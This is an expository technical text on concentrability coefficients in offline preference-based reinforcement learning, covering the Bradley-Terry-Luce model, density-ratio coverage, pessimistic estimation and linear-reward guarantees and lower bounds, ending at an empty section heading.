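# Concentrability coefficients in offline preference-based reinforcement learning

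## Preference data, coverage and the two kinds of concentrability

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning methods learn how to act from a fixed set of human comparisons. In each comparison, a person looks at two options, such as two answers to the same question, and marks the better one. The algorithm cannot collect more comparisons while it learns. The best-known application is fine-tuning large language models, where the options are texts that a model wrote. In other applications, each option is a trajectory, a sequence of actions and their consequences.

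An offline learner cannot try an unfamiliar behaviour and have people judge it, as an online learner can. It has only the existing comparisons, which may contain little or nothing about the behaviour it ends up favouring. A concentrability coefficient describes how well the data cover a policy's behaviour. It measures how much more weight the policy puts on some behaviour than the data do, and it is infinite if the data omit that behaviour. Some guarantees need the coefficient to be small for a single policy, and others need it to be small for every policy under consideration. In large problems, a guarantee of the first kind is often usable where one of the second kind is vacuous.

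### Policies, rewards and the BTL model

A policy, such as a language model, is a rule, usually a random one, for choosing a response to a prompt. Policy π gives response a to prompt x with probability π(a|x). Prompts come from a fixed distribution. In the simplest setting, called a contextual bandit, each prompt gets one response, and that response has no later effects.

The theory assumes that human judgments depend on an unobserved true reward r*(x,a), which measures how good response a is as an answer to x. A reward model r̂ is an estimate of r*, in practice usually a neural network that developers fit to the comparisons. The value J(π) of a policy π is the average true reward of its responses. A guarantee for the policy π̂ that an algorithm outputs is relative to a comparator policy π*, which is often but not necessarily the best policy. The suboptimality of π̂ is the gap J(π*) − J(π̂).

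*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of producing a comparison dataset. One draws n prompts, draws two responses to each independently from a reference policy π_ref (typically a language model already trained on example answers), and records which response wins and which loses. In general the compared responses can come from any data distribution μ, but in language modelling μ is usually π_ref.

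Getting from wins and losses to rewards takes an assumption, and most analyses make the same one. The Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model holds that

P(a beats b | x) = σ(r*(x,a) − r*(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function.

When two responses have equal reward, each wins half the time. A response whose reward is one unit higher wins 73% of comparisons, one two units higher wins 88%, and one four units higher wins 98%. The standard estimate r̂ is the maximum-likelihood one, the reward function in a chosen class R that makes the observed wins and losses most probable.

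The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so comparisons cannot reveal their level. Responses with rewards 2 and 1 have the same win probabilities as responses with rewards 7 and 6. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the unknown level can also differ between prompts, and the labels don't show whether a good answer to one prompt is better than a good answer to another. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) explain in their monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant c(x) to every reward for prompt x leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged but shifts the value of every policy by the average of c(x). Comparisons therefore cannot be used to estimate the value of a single policy.

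Differences in value are unaffected, because two policies facing the same prompts gain the same constant. Suboptimality is such a difference, so it remains well defined. A method that works with values directly needs a baseline, however, so Chen and colleagues subtract the value of a fixed calibration policy. The reference policy can serve as this baseline. Let V(π) = J(π) − J(π_ref) be the gain of a policy over the reference, and let V̂(π) be the same gain computed with r̂.

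The sigmoid also makes large reward gaps hard to tell apart. The better response wins 98.2% of the time at a gap of four units and 99.3% at five, so distinguishing the two gaps takes many comparisons, and the number needed grows exponentially with the gap. Bounds for preference data therefore carry factors such as e^(2R_max), where R_max is the largest possible reward. Huang and colleagues regard this as intrinsic to the BTL model. The factor multiplies the coverage term in the bound, and more coverage does not remove it.

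### Measuring coverage with density ratios

The basic quantity is the density ratio π(a|x)/μ(a|x). A ratio of 5 means that the policy gives that response five times as often as the data contain it. The analyses summarise the ratio for a whole policy in one of two ways:

C_inf(π) = the maximum of π(a|x)/μ(a|x) over all prompts and responses

C^π = E_π[π(a|x)/μ(a|x)], the average of the ratio over the policy's own responses

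With μ = π_ref, the average becomes C^π = E_π[π/π_ref], the form that Huang and colleagues use. The average and the maximum both equal 1 when the policy matches the data distribution, and both exceed 1 otherwise. Both are infinite when the policy can give a response that the data distribution never produces. The average is never larger than the maximum, and C^π − 1 is the chi-squared divergence of the policy from the data distribution, which some authors define with an extra factor of one half.

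Why should an average of ratios, of all things, control how far one can trust a reward model? A short calculation shows it. Take μ = π_ref and let e(x,a) = r̂(x,a) − r*(x,a) be the error of the reward model. The error in the estimated gain of a policy, V̂(π) − V(π), equals the average of (π/π_ref − 1)·e over responses drawn from the reference. On any one prompt the factor π/π_ref − 1 averages to zero, so one may subtract from e its own average on that prompt and change nothing. That disposes of the constant which comparisons cannot identify. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the root-mean-squares of its factors, then gives

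|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ √(C^π − 1) · √Var(e),

where Var(e) is the variance of the error among reference responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

Fitting the comparisons controls this variance. If a and b are independent draws from π_ref, the average of (e(x,a) − e(x,b))² is exactly 2·Var(e), and the maximum-likelihood fit learns the gap between two rewards. For a finite class R that contains the true reward, Var(e) shrinks in proportion to log|R|/n, apart from the exponential factor already mentioned. The error in the estimated gain of a policy is therefore at most of order √(C^π log|R|/n) (most authors write C^π instead of the slightly smaller C^π − 1). Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and a policy with four times the coefficient needs four times as many for the same accuracy.

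Suppose a single prompt has three possible responses, which the reference policy generates with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01.

| Policy (probabilities of the three responses) | C_inf | C^π |
|---|---|---|
| The reference itself (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) | 1 | 1 |
| Always the first (1, 0, 0) | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Always the second (0, 1, 0) | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Always the third (0, 0, 1) | 100 | 100 |
| A mixture (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | 10 | 1.83 |

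For a policy that always gives the same response, both coefficients equal one divided by the reference probability of that response, which is 1/0.60, 1/0.39 or 1/0.01 for the three responses. The coefficients differ for the mixture. It gives the third response ten times as often as the reference does, so its maximum ratio is 10, but it gives that response only a tenth of the time, and its average ratio is 1.83. A bound in terms of C_inf would be the same as if all the mixture's responses were as poorly covered as its worst.

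Counting pairs leads to the same conclusion. Out of 1,000 pairs drawn from this reference, about 468 compare the first response with the second. About 20 compare the third response with one of the other two, and only these pairs provide information about the third response. The remaining 512 compare a response with itself and provide no information, since the BTL model gives such a pair even odds whatever the reward. Self-comparisons are this common because there are only three responses; a language model seldom writes the same long text twice.

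### One policy or all of them

Single-policy concentrability requires the coefficient to be finite for the comparator policy. All-policy concentrability, also called global or uniform coverage, requires it to be finite for every candidate policy. Either condition can use C_inf or C^π, and the choice affects how tight the resulting bound is.

Requiring only that a coefficient be finite is sometimes too weak a condition. A language model gives every possible text some positive probability, so on a finite set of texts every coefficient is finite, but it can still be enormous. If a policy assigns each token of one particular 100-token answer twice the probability that the reference does, its density ratio on that answer is 2^100, about 10^30. For this reason authors also use "single-policy" and "all-policy concentrability" to describe what a bound scales with. Huang and colleagues describe an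 algorithm as having single-policy concentrability when the number of samples it needs grows with C^π* (the coefficient of the comparator), and as having only all-policy concentrability when the number grows with the largest C^π among all candidates. In the earlier example, with the first response as comparator, the relevant coefficient is 1.67 for a single-policy guarantee and 100 for an all-policy one, a sixtyfold difference in the number of comparisons.

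All-policy concentrability is a strong condition. If every policy is a candidate, one of them always gives the rarest response, so the largest coefficient is one divided by the smallest probability in the data distribution. With K possible responses, that is at least K. For texts of 100 tokens over a vocabulary of 50,000, K is about 10^470, so no dataset could usefully satisfy the condition unless the problem is narrowed, either by restricting the candidate policies or by relying on feature coverage. Under feature coverage, responses share measurable features, so the value of a response that nobody ever compared can be estimated from similar ones. All-policy concentrability also requires the wrong kind of data, namely many comparisons involving bad responses, including some that no sensible policy would give.

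Single-policy concentrability requires much less. The data must include the comparator policy's behavior in reasonable proportion, but can be sparse or missing elsewhere. The stronger theorems hold for all comparators simultaneously, each with its own coefficient, so the comparator need not be known in advance. The learned policy therefore competes with the best policy that the data cover well. Huang and colleagues point out that, because the reference policy has coefficient 1, such a guarantee also ensures that the learned policy is never much worse than the model from which training started.

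If the best response is also rare, as when the third response in the example is the best, its coefficient is 100 under either condition, and the single-policy guarantee against it is just as weak. One can use a better-covered comparator, but the guarantee then doesn't bound the distance to the true optimum. If the third response has a probability of exactly zero, the data cannot determine its reward without extra assumptions, because two reward functions that differ only on that response fit every possible dataset equally well. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, reaches the same conclusion for offline learning generally, that an infinite coefficient rules out consistent improvement unless some further structure links what the data cover to what they miss.

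### Where suboptimality comes from

The reason why some methods need all-policy coverage becomes visible when one splits the suboptimality into parts. Adding and subtracting the estimated gains of the comparator and of the chosen policy gives an exact identity:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = {V(π*) − V̂(π*)} + {V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)} + {V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)}.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) splits the suboptimality of a learned policy into intrinsic uncertainty, optimisation error and spurious correlation. It proves this decomposition for sequential decision problems, where errors accumulate over the steps.

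The middle part compares the estimated gains of two policies. A greedy policy maximises the estimated reward without allowing for uncertainty, so no candidate has a higher estimate, and this part is zero or negative. It can be positive only if training stopped short of the maximum or the comparator lies outside the set of candidates.

Intrinsic uncertainty is the estimation error at the comparator. The comparator does not depend on the data, and by the calculation above this error is at most of order √(C^π* log|R|/n), so coverage of that one policy is enough to control it.

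Spurious correlation, the estimation error at the chosen policy π̂, is different because the algorithm uses the same estimates to choose π̂. A response whose reward the model overestimates is more likely to be chosen, so errors that would be harmless on average become harmful. Suppose the three-response example has only 100 pairs, and the third response's true reward is one unit lower than that of either of the others. About two pairs compare it with another response. It wins each with probability 27%, so it wins both about 7% of the time. When it does, maximum likelihood pushes its reward as high as the class allows, and the greedy policy always chooses it. The roughly 47 comparisons between the first and second responses measure the difference between those two well, but they don't affect this outcome.

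The coefficient C^π̂ governs this error, but π̂ is unknown until the data are collected. A proof for the greedy method must therefore allow for the largest coefficient of any candidate policy, which is why it assumes all-policy concentrability. The greedy method does need this condition, although the upper bound alone does not prove it. Chen and colleagues construct a two-option problem, with rewards observed directly, in which the best option makes up nearly all the data and the greedy choice still loses a fixed amount on average, no matter how large the dataset is.

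### What pessimism changes

Pessimism means scoring each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data, or by a penalised value that has the same effect. Suppose a width b(π) satisfies, with high probability, |V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ b(π) for every candidate policy at once. A pessimistic algorithm then maximises V_low(π) = V̂(π) − b(π) instead of V̂(π). The Cauchy–Schwarz bound gives such a width, equal to a constant times √((C^π − 1) log|R|/n). It covers all policies at once without loosening the bound, because the only random event it relies on is that the single reward model r̂ has small error variance.

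Now run the same split with V_low where V̂ stood. At the chosen policy the term is V_low(π̂) − V(π̂), and it cannot be positive, because V_low is a lower bound on the truth. The middle term is again zero or negative, this time because π̂ maximises V_low. At the comparator the term is V(π*) − V_low(π*), which is at most 2b(π*). Adding up,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2b(π*).

The bound no longer depends on how well the data cover the chosen policy. That policy's estimated value may still be badly wrong, but its final score can now only be too low. The method may therefore reject a poorly covered policy that is actually the best, but it will no longer select one because its value was overestimated by chance.

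In the three-response example with n = 1,000, and with the constant and the logarithm set to one for illustration, the widths for the policies that always give the first, second and third response are 0.026, 0.040 and 0.315. The algorithm picks the third response over the first only if its estimated reward is higher by more than 0.29. If the reference policy is a candidate, its width and gain are both zero by definition. The chosen policy must then have a pessimistic gain of at least zero and, with high probability, a true gain of at least zero.

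Pessimism can also reject better responses. A third response that is truly better than the first by 0.2 still ranks below it, even if the reward model estimates the third perfectly. The bound allows for this, since 2b is 0.63 for a comparator that always gives the third response, but a developer who cares about rare excellent answers gains little from pessimism except safety. When the data cover everything evenly, the widths are all similar, the penalty hardly changes the ranking, and the greedy method does about as well. Pessimism has an advantage when coverage is uneven, and comparisons between samples of a single trained model are an extreme case of this.

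When the learner observes rewards, even a better method cannot also remove the comparator's error. Jin and colleagues derive a lower bound showing that intrinsic uncertainty is unavoidable, so an algorithm whose loss depends only on the coverage of the optimal policy is already optimal up to factors in the problem's dimension and horizon.

### Where the coefficients come from

Concentrability is older than preference learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action brings an observable reward and changes the state of the environment, so a policy influences which states it meets later. The density ratio therefore compares how often a policy visits each state and action with how often they appear in the data. In *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, Munos and Szepesvári (2008) analysed an algorithm that repeatedly fits an estimate of long-run reward to sampled transitions,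 and their error bounds scale with the concentrability of the distributions of future states. They assumed a simulator that could generate samples on demand, so their setting was not offline in the present sense. Jin and colleagues list the paper with more than a dozen other analyses of policy learning that all require a bounded coefficient, mostly one that takes a supremum over all states and actions.

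*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gave the single-policy version its present role. In the existing theory, imitation learning suited expert data and standard offline methods suited data that covered everything, but most real datasets fell somewhere in between. The paper's coefficient C* is the maximum density ratio for the optimal policy alone. It equals 1 for pure expert data and, when coverage is uniform, is at most one divided by the smallest probability in the data, so it can describe both kinds of dataset and those in between.

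Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove matching upper and lower bounds. For a bandit with a single prompt and N observed rewards, picking the option with the highest lower confidence bound has a suboptimality of order √(C*/N), and no method can improve on that rate when C* is 2 or more. When C* is below 2, the best option accounts for more than half the data, and choosing the most frequent option is far better, with an error that falls exponentially in N. The lower-confidence-bound rule cannot be optimal in both cases unless it is tuned using knowledge of whether C* is below 2. With S ≥ 2 prompts, the rule doesn't need this knowledge. It achieves √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N, which is optimal for every C*, and the error moves smoothly from the fast 1/N rate of imitation learning to the usual 1/√N as C* increases from 1.

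A 2026 monograph by Chen and colleagues states these results. For the bandit with A options, the lower-confidence-bound rule loses at most 4√(C* log(4A/δ)/N) with probability at least 1 − δ, once N is at least 8C* log(2/δ), and it can be run without knowing C*. For problems with successive decisions, the bounds have tightened since 2021, when Rashidinejad and colleagues left a gap of a factor 1/(1−γ)² in sample size between their upper and lower bounds. Here γ is the discount on future rewards, and 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. The monograph presents a proof, first published in 2024, that a pessimistic algorithm needs about SC*/((1−γ)³ε²) samples to come within ε of the optimum, where S is now the number of states. It also presents a lower bound that matches this up to logarithms at every level of accuracy. Finally, it gives a refined C* that caps the optimal policy's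 visiting frequency at 1/S before dividing. The capped coefficient can fall below 1, and most of the bounds still hold with it.

As described earlier, learning from comparisons is harder than learning from observed rewards because comparisons don't reveal the absolute level of rewards, and the number of comparisons needed to measure a reward gap grows exponentially with its size. When people compare whole trajectories, the density ratios are also taken over whole trajectories and can be much larger. The preference setting is easier in one respect, because in language-model training the developer has the reference policy and can compute the density ratio π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) for any given response. The policy that produced a hospital's or website's records is often unknown.

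## Linear rewards: a greedy policy that fails and a pessimistic one that works

Feature coverage draws on judgments of similar responses, so it needs an assumption about how the rewards of different responses relate. The simplest is that reward is a weighted sum of known features. Under this assumption, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) show in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the greedy policy can keep falling short of the best policy however much data it has. On the same problem, a pessimistic policy improves at the best possible rate.

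### The covariance of feature differences

Suppose the true reward is r*(x,a) = θ*ᵀφ(x,a), where φ(x,a) is a vector of d known features describing response a to prompt x, and θ* is an unknown vector of weights. For a language model, Zhu and colleagues take φ to be the input to the network's final layer, so learning the reward means fitting only that layer. Feature vectors have Euclidean norm at most L and weight vectors at most B, so every reward lies between −LB and LB.

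In the i-th pair, a person compares responses a_i and b_i to prompt x_i. Under the BTL model a_i wins with probability σ(θ*ᵀz_i), where z_i = φ(x_i,a_i) − φ(x_i,b_i) is the difference between the two feature vectors. The labels depend on the features only through these differences, and one d×d matrix summarises which differences the dataset contains:

Σ_D = (1/n) Σ_i z_i z_iᵀ.

Σ_D is the covariance of the feature differences z_i. For any direction u in feature space, uᵀΣ_D u is the average of (uᵀz_i)² over the pairs. This average is large if the compared responses often differ along u. If they never do, it is zero, and the labels contain no information about the weight in that direction.

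Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues bounds the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ f, where f = C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²) and γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)).

C is a universal constant, and the length on the left is ‖u‖ = √(uᵀ(Σ_D + λI)u). (The printed lemma has LB in the exponents, but its proof correctly uses 2LB, because two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by 2LB.) This length gives little weight to errors in directions where the pairs seldom differ. The lemma therefore guarantees accurate predictions for pairs like those in the data, but it allows large errors in directions that the data barely cover. The small number λ makes the matrix invertible, but it adds the term λB² to the bound.

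The proof compares the curvature of the log-likelihood with the noise in its gradient. A pair whose rewards differ by g contributes σ(g)(1 − σ(g)) to the curvature, which is at least γ. Moving the weights a distance ‖Δ‖ from θ* therefore lowers the log-likelihood by at least γ‖Δ‖², apart from the effect of noise. The noise is the gradient at θ*, an average of n independent terms with mean zero, and its size is about √(d/n). Since θ̂ fits the data at least as well as θ*, γ‖Δ‖² is at most about √(d/n)·‖Δ‖, and dividing by γ‖Δ‖ gives the lemma.

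This argument holds whichever pairs people judged. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, had already proved the same result for the special case in which every item has its own weight. They also showed that no estimator can achieve a squared error below order d/n in this measure. The choice of pairs matters only for questions about a particular policy.

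### Pessimistic maximum likelihood, step by step

The algorithm builds a confidence set around the fitted weights θ̂, containing every weight vector θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖ ≤ f. This set is an ellipsoid that is longer in directions where the compared responses rarely differ. By the lemma, it contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ.

Next, the algorithm gives each policy its worst-case value over the ellipsoid. Let φ_π be the average feature vector of the responses that policy π gives, taken over prompts, and let v be a fixed reference vector, whose purpose the next subsection explains. The score is

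J_low(π) = min over θ in the ellipsoid of θᵀ(φ_π − v) = θ̂ᵀ(φ_π − v) − f·κ(π),

κ(π) = √((φ_π − v)ᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹(φ_π − v)).

The minimum has this closed form because a linear function on an ellipsoid is lowest at a single boundary point, which has an explicit formula. If the length limit B cuts off part of the ellipsoid, the formula can give a value slightly below the true minimum, but this is still a valid lower bound. The algorithm returns the policy with the highest J_low.

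The concentrability coefficient in this analysis is κ(π). It is a form of feature coverage, since it depends on the policy's responses only through their average features. Averaging also reduces the penalty when a policy's features point in opposite directions on different prompts. All prompts share one weight vector, so the uncertainties cancel before the penalty applies.

Theorem 3.2 (2023) then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

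J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2f·κ(π*).

Zhu and colleagues fold the 2 into the constant. The proof uses the three-part split of suboptimality from the previous section, with J_low as the estimate. In the bound, d is the number of unknown weights, so a reward model with four times as many features needs about four times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. The factor 1/γ grows exponentially with the size of the reward gaps. The term λB² comes from making the matrix invertible. With λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), it equals the statistical term and raises f by a factor of only √2. If the pairs cover every direction in which the allowed weight vectors can vary, λ can be zero.

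The bound depends on coverage only through κ(π*), the coefficient of the comparator π*, so the theorem is a single-policy guarantee. It still holds if any other policy replaces π* on both sides of the bound.

### Why one must subtract a reference vector

Zhu and colleagues explain v with an example that has one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1,1) and (1,0). Every pair compares these two responses, so every feature difference is (0,1) up to sign, and Σ_D has a 1 in its lower right corner and zeros elsewhere. Comparisons cannot reveal the first feature's weight, because it adds the same amount to both rewards.

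Without a reference vector, the coefficient for always giving the first response is √(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)). It is about 10 at λ = 0.01 and about 100 at λ = 0.0001, and it grows without limit as λ goes to zero. Yet the data are as good as they could be for choosing between these two responses. With the reference vector v = (1,0), the vector to be covered is (1,1) − (1,0) = (0,1), and the coefficient is 1/√(1 + λ), which is at most 1.

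The subtraction lowers every policy's value by the same amount, so it doesn't change the true ranking of policies or the greedy choice. It does change the penalties, and therefore the pessimistic choice. With v = 0 and λ = 0.01, the two responses have coefficients of 10.05 and 10.00. Their penalties are almost equal and hardly affect the ranking, so the algorithm is close to greedy. With v = (1,0), the coefficients are 0.995 and 0, so the penalty does affect the ranking.

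The reference vector is related to the baseline from the previous section. Suppose each response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others, and the pairs are independent draws from the reference policy. Take v to be the reference policy's average feature vector. With a large dataset and λ near zero, κ(π)² = (C^π − 1)/2, so κ depends on the policy only through the average density ratio C^π. For general reward functions, the pessimistic rule in *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) likewise subtracts a multiple of √(C(π) − 1), where C(π) is the policy's coverage coefficient.

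### Coverage on a comparison graph

When every item has its own feature, Σ_D is the weighted Laplacian of a comparison graph. Each item is a node, and an edge joins two items if anyone compared them, with a weight equal to their share of all comparisons. Shah and colleagues show that the items' scores are identifiable only if this graph is connected.

Suppose a dataset compares three responses to one prompt, A, B and C. 99% of the pairs compare A with B, 1% compare B with C, and none compare A with C. With v set to B's feature vector, the coefficient is √(1/0.99), or about 1, for a policy that always gives A, and √(1/0.01) = 10 for one that always gives C. The error bound is proportional to κ/√n, so the same guarantee takes about 100 times as many comparisons when C is the comparator. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, 9,900 compare A with B and 100 compare B with C. If the rewards are nearly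 equal, the standard errors of the two estimated reward gaps are about 0.02 and 0.2. With no B–C pairs, C's coefficient is infinite, however many A–B pairs there are.

Treating the graph as an electrical circuit gives the coefficient for larger graphs. If each edge is a wire whose conductance equals its share of the pairs, κ² for one item measured from another is the resistance between them. Resistances in series add, so the coefficient for C measured from A is √(1/0.99 + 1/0.01), about 10.05. Parallel paths lower the resistance. If 1% of the pairs were switched from A–B to A–C, the coefficient for C measured from B would fall from 10 to about 7.1.

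*Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) proves that when people compare each joined pair k times and k is large, the relative error of the estimated qualities scales as √(R/k), where R is the graph's resistance. A lower bound matches this up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how unequal the qualities are. If N items form a line and people compare each only with its neighbours, the error bound grows as √N. If people instead compare every item with one central item, the bound does not grow with N, although the number of comparisons is the same.

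Density ratios can miss which responses were compared with each other. Suppose half the pairs compare A with B and the other half compare C with D. Each response makes up a quarter of the responses in the data, so a policy that always gives one of them has a density ratio of only 4, but the data do not show whether A is better than C. This can happen when someone chooses the pairs by hand or takes each pair from a different model. It does not happen when both responses in a pair are drawn independently from one policy, because any two responses the policy can give will eventually be compared. The same matrix can also show which new pairs would reduce the uncertainty most, as a later section discusses.

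The example also shows that the reference vector v acts as a default choice. With C as the reference, C has a coefficient of zero, and A and B have coefficients of about 10. The algorithm then returns C unless it can conclude with confidence from the data that another response is better. This version makes no mistake if C is the best response, but if A is the best, it needs far more data than the version with B as the reference. Theorem 3.2 holds for every v, but one has to choose v without knowing which policy is best. Zhu and colleagues recommend the most common feature vector in the data, which here is B's, since B appears in every pair.

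### Four responses on which the greedy policy fails

Theorem 3.9 (2023) compares the greedy policy with the pessimistic one. The example has one prompt, four responses with three features each, and true weights θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, and one is between responses 2 and 3.

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
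| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

Response 4 is the best, but the data include no comparisons with it, so its density ratio is infinite. However, the features of responses 4 and 3 differ by (0,1,0), exactly as those of responses 1 and 2 do, so the n − 1 comparisons of responses 1 and 2 also measure how much better response 4 is than response 3.

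The weight of the first feature affects only the single comparison between responses 2 and 3. Response 3 is better by one unit, so response 2 wins that comparison with probability σ(−1), about 27%. If response 2 wins, maximum likelihood raises the first weight as far as the length limit (B = 2) allows. For large n the estimate is about 1.36, although the true weight is −1. Because the estimate is positive, response 1 has a higher fitted reward than response 4, and response 2 has a higher fitted reward than response 3. The greedy policy then chooses response 1 or 2 and loses 1.0 or 1.1 compared with response 4.

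This gives a loss at every sample size only if the estimate is also positive often enough when n is small. The length limit applies to the weights jointly, so the first estimate could fail to be positive if response 1 beat response 2 so often that the second weight reached the limit by itself. Checking the likelihood shows that this cannot happen if response 1 wins at most 80% of those comparisons. The probability of that is lowest with a single comparison, which response 1 must lose, and is still about 47%. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.27 × 0.47 × 1.0, or about 0.13, for every n above 1, compared with the 0.1 stated in the theorem. Zhu and colleagues' printed proof multiplies similar numbers but covers only n above 500, where the loss is close to 0.27.

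The pessimistic policy uses the same fitted weights. With v = 0 and λ near zero, the coefficient of response 4 is √(n/(n − 1)), which is at most √2. (The appendix omits the square root.) The coefficients of responses 1 and 2 are about √n, because only one of the n pairs varies the first feature. Since f shrinks as 1/√n, the penalty on response 4 goes to zero as n grows, but the penalties on responses 1 and 2 do not shrink. With high probability, the scores of responses 1 and 2 are no higher than their true rewards, −0.9 and −1, and the score of response 4 approaches 0.1. Theorem 3.2 bounds the suboptimality by a constant times log(1/δ)/√n.

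Zhu and colleagues also simulated this bandit, with n from 10 to 500 and 100 repetitions at each size. The error of the fitted weights, measured as in Lemma 3.1, fell steadily as n grew, but the greedy policy did not improve. The pessimistic policy's suboptimality shrank towards zero. These results agree with the calculation but are not independent evidence, because the problem was designed to show a difference between the two methods.

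The example depends on there being only one comparison between responses 2 and 3, however large n is. If these comparisons were a fixed share of the data, say 1%, the first weight would eventually settle near −1 and the greedy policy would recover after some hundreds or thousands of pairs. A small enough share could delay the recovery by any amount. The theorem therefore rules out any guarantee for the greedy policy that depends only on n and the comparator's coefficient, but it does not show that greedy training fails on a given dataset. Zhu and colleagues connect the result with overoptimisation, in which the true reward of a language model first rises and then falls as training pushes up the learned reward. Errors on poorly covered responses could well produce that pattern, but a four-response bandit cannot establish that they do.

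### The matching lower bound

Theorem 3.10 (2023) shows that pessimism cannot do much better than Theorem 3.2, and neither can any other method. Consider all problems in which the comparator's coefficient, with v = 0, is at most Λ. If d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n is at least a constant times dΛ², there are features for which every algorithm has, on some problem in the family, a suboptimality of at least

C·Λ·√(d/n).

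The construction has d/3 prompts with three responses each. For every prompt, most comparisons are between the second and third responses, and only a share 2/Λ² are between the first and third. The first response is better or worse than the second by a small amount Δ, independently for each prompt. Only about 6n/(dΛ²) comparisons per prompt involve the first response, which is too few to tell whether it is better or worse if Δ is of order Λ√(d/n) or smaller. The learner then guesses wrong on a constant fraction of the prompts and loses Δ on each.

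The upper and lower bounds agree in their dependence on d, n and Λ. They differ in γ because all the rewards in the construction lie close together, so the lower bound has no factor for the reward range. Later work has proved lower bounds directly for policies instead of linear weights. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives one, in terms of coverage and dimension, for any learner that relies on pairs from a fixed base policy. If the pairs come from another model, the bound uses the coverage of that model's responses instead.

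### Rankings of more than two responses

People can also rank K responses at once. In the Plackett–Luce model, a person picks the best of the K with probability proportional to e^reward, then repeats this with those that remain. For K = 2 this is the BTL model. We can fit the whole ranking, or split it into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fit those as ordinary comparisons, as OpenAI did for its 2022 language model InstructGPT. Zhu and colleagues prove guarantees of the form of Theorem 3.2 for both, with a covariance that averages over all the pairs in each ranking. Their bound for the whole-ranking fit has an extra factor of K², which they attribute to a loose proof. The whole-ranking fit has smaller asymptotic variance, and it had smaller error in their simulations with K = 4 and K = 9, with a wider gap at K = 9. Both approaches remain in use. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from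 Human Feedback* (2025), the Starling 7B and 34B language models used a loss based on whole rankings. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), on reward learning for robots, notes that splitting keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking.

### Fixed features and the reward range

All these results assume known, fixed features. Developers usually train the whole network of a reward model, so the features change while the weights are being fitted, and an ellipsoid around the final layer's weights does not capture that uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues extend Lemma 3.1 to nonlinear rewards, but their extended bound contains a term that is proportional to the reward's curvature in its parameters and does not shrink as n grows. They leave open how to remove it. The linear model with a fixed encoder is still common in theory. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025)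 uses it, together with the worst case over a confidence set, to argue that its regulariser amounts to pessimism.

The algorithm also has no direct implementation when the reward is a neural network, because there is no ellipsoid to minimise over. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original model, which developers already add in policy training, plays a similar role. Their theory gives a reason for that penalty but does not prove a bound for it. They also assume that the final policy maximises the score, whereas practical fine-tuning moves an existing model only part of the way. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) extends pessimism to an objective with a KL penalty, which is closer to that practice. Pessimism can also be built into the reward fit itself. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*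 (2025) describes one such method, VPO, which adds a regularising term to the likelihood and needs no confidence set. With linear rewards and sufficient coverage, its suboptimality also falls as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

The suboptimality bound contains 1/γ, which is about e^(2LB), so the number of comparisons it requires grows as 1/γ², exponentially in the reward range. This factor is about 91 if rewards lie between −1 and 1, 3,200 between −2 and 2, and 164,000 between −3 and 3. Part of this is probably slack in the proof, since measuring one gap at the edge of the range takes a number of comparisons proportional only to 1/γ. But the exponential growth is real, and Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error diverges if the scores may be arbitrarily large.

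Learners that can request new comparisons have ways to avoid the exponential factor. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes online work that does so by measuring regret, the loss accumulated during learning, in preferences instead of rewards. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves a regret bound for a bandit without prompts that is polynomial in all the parameters of the model, including the reward range. Both approaches choose what people compare next, so neither helps with a fixed dataset.

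For trajectories of H steps, the exponent becomes 2HLB because rewards add up across steps. With ten steps and rewards between −0.5 and 0.5, 1/γ is about 22,000. Zhu and colleagues extend the pessimistic guarantee to comparisons of whole trajectories, provided the learner knows how actions change the state. If people instead compare single actions by their long-run consequences, the fitted model estimates the value of taking an action and then acting optimally. A pessimistic method requires a lower bound on the value of every candidate policy, and Zhu and colleagues leave open how to get one from such data.

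## Comparisons of whole trajectories with general reward models

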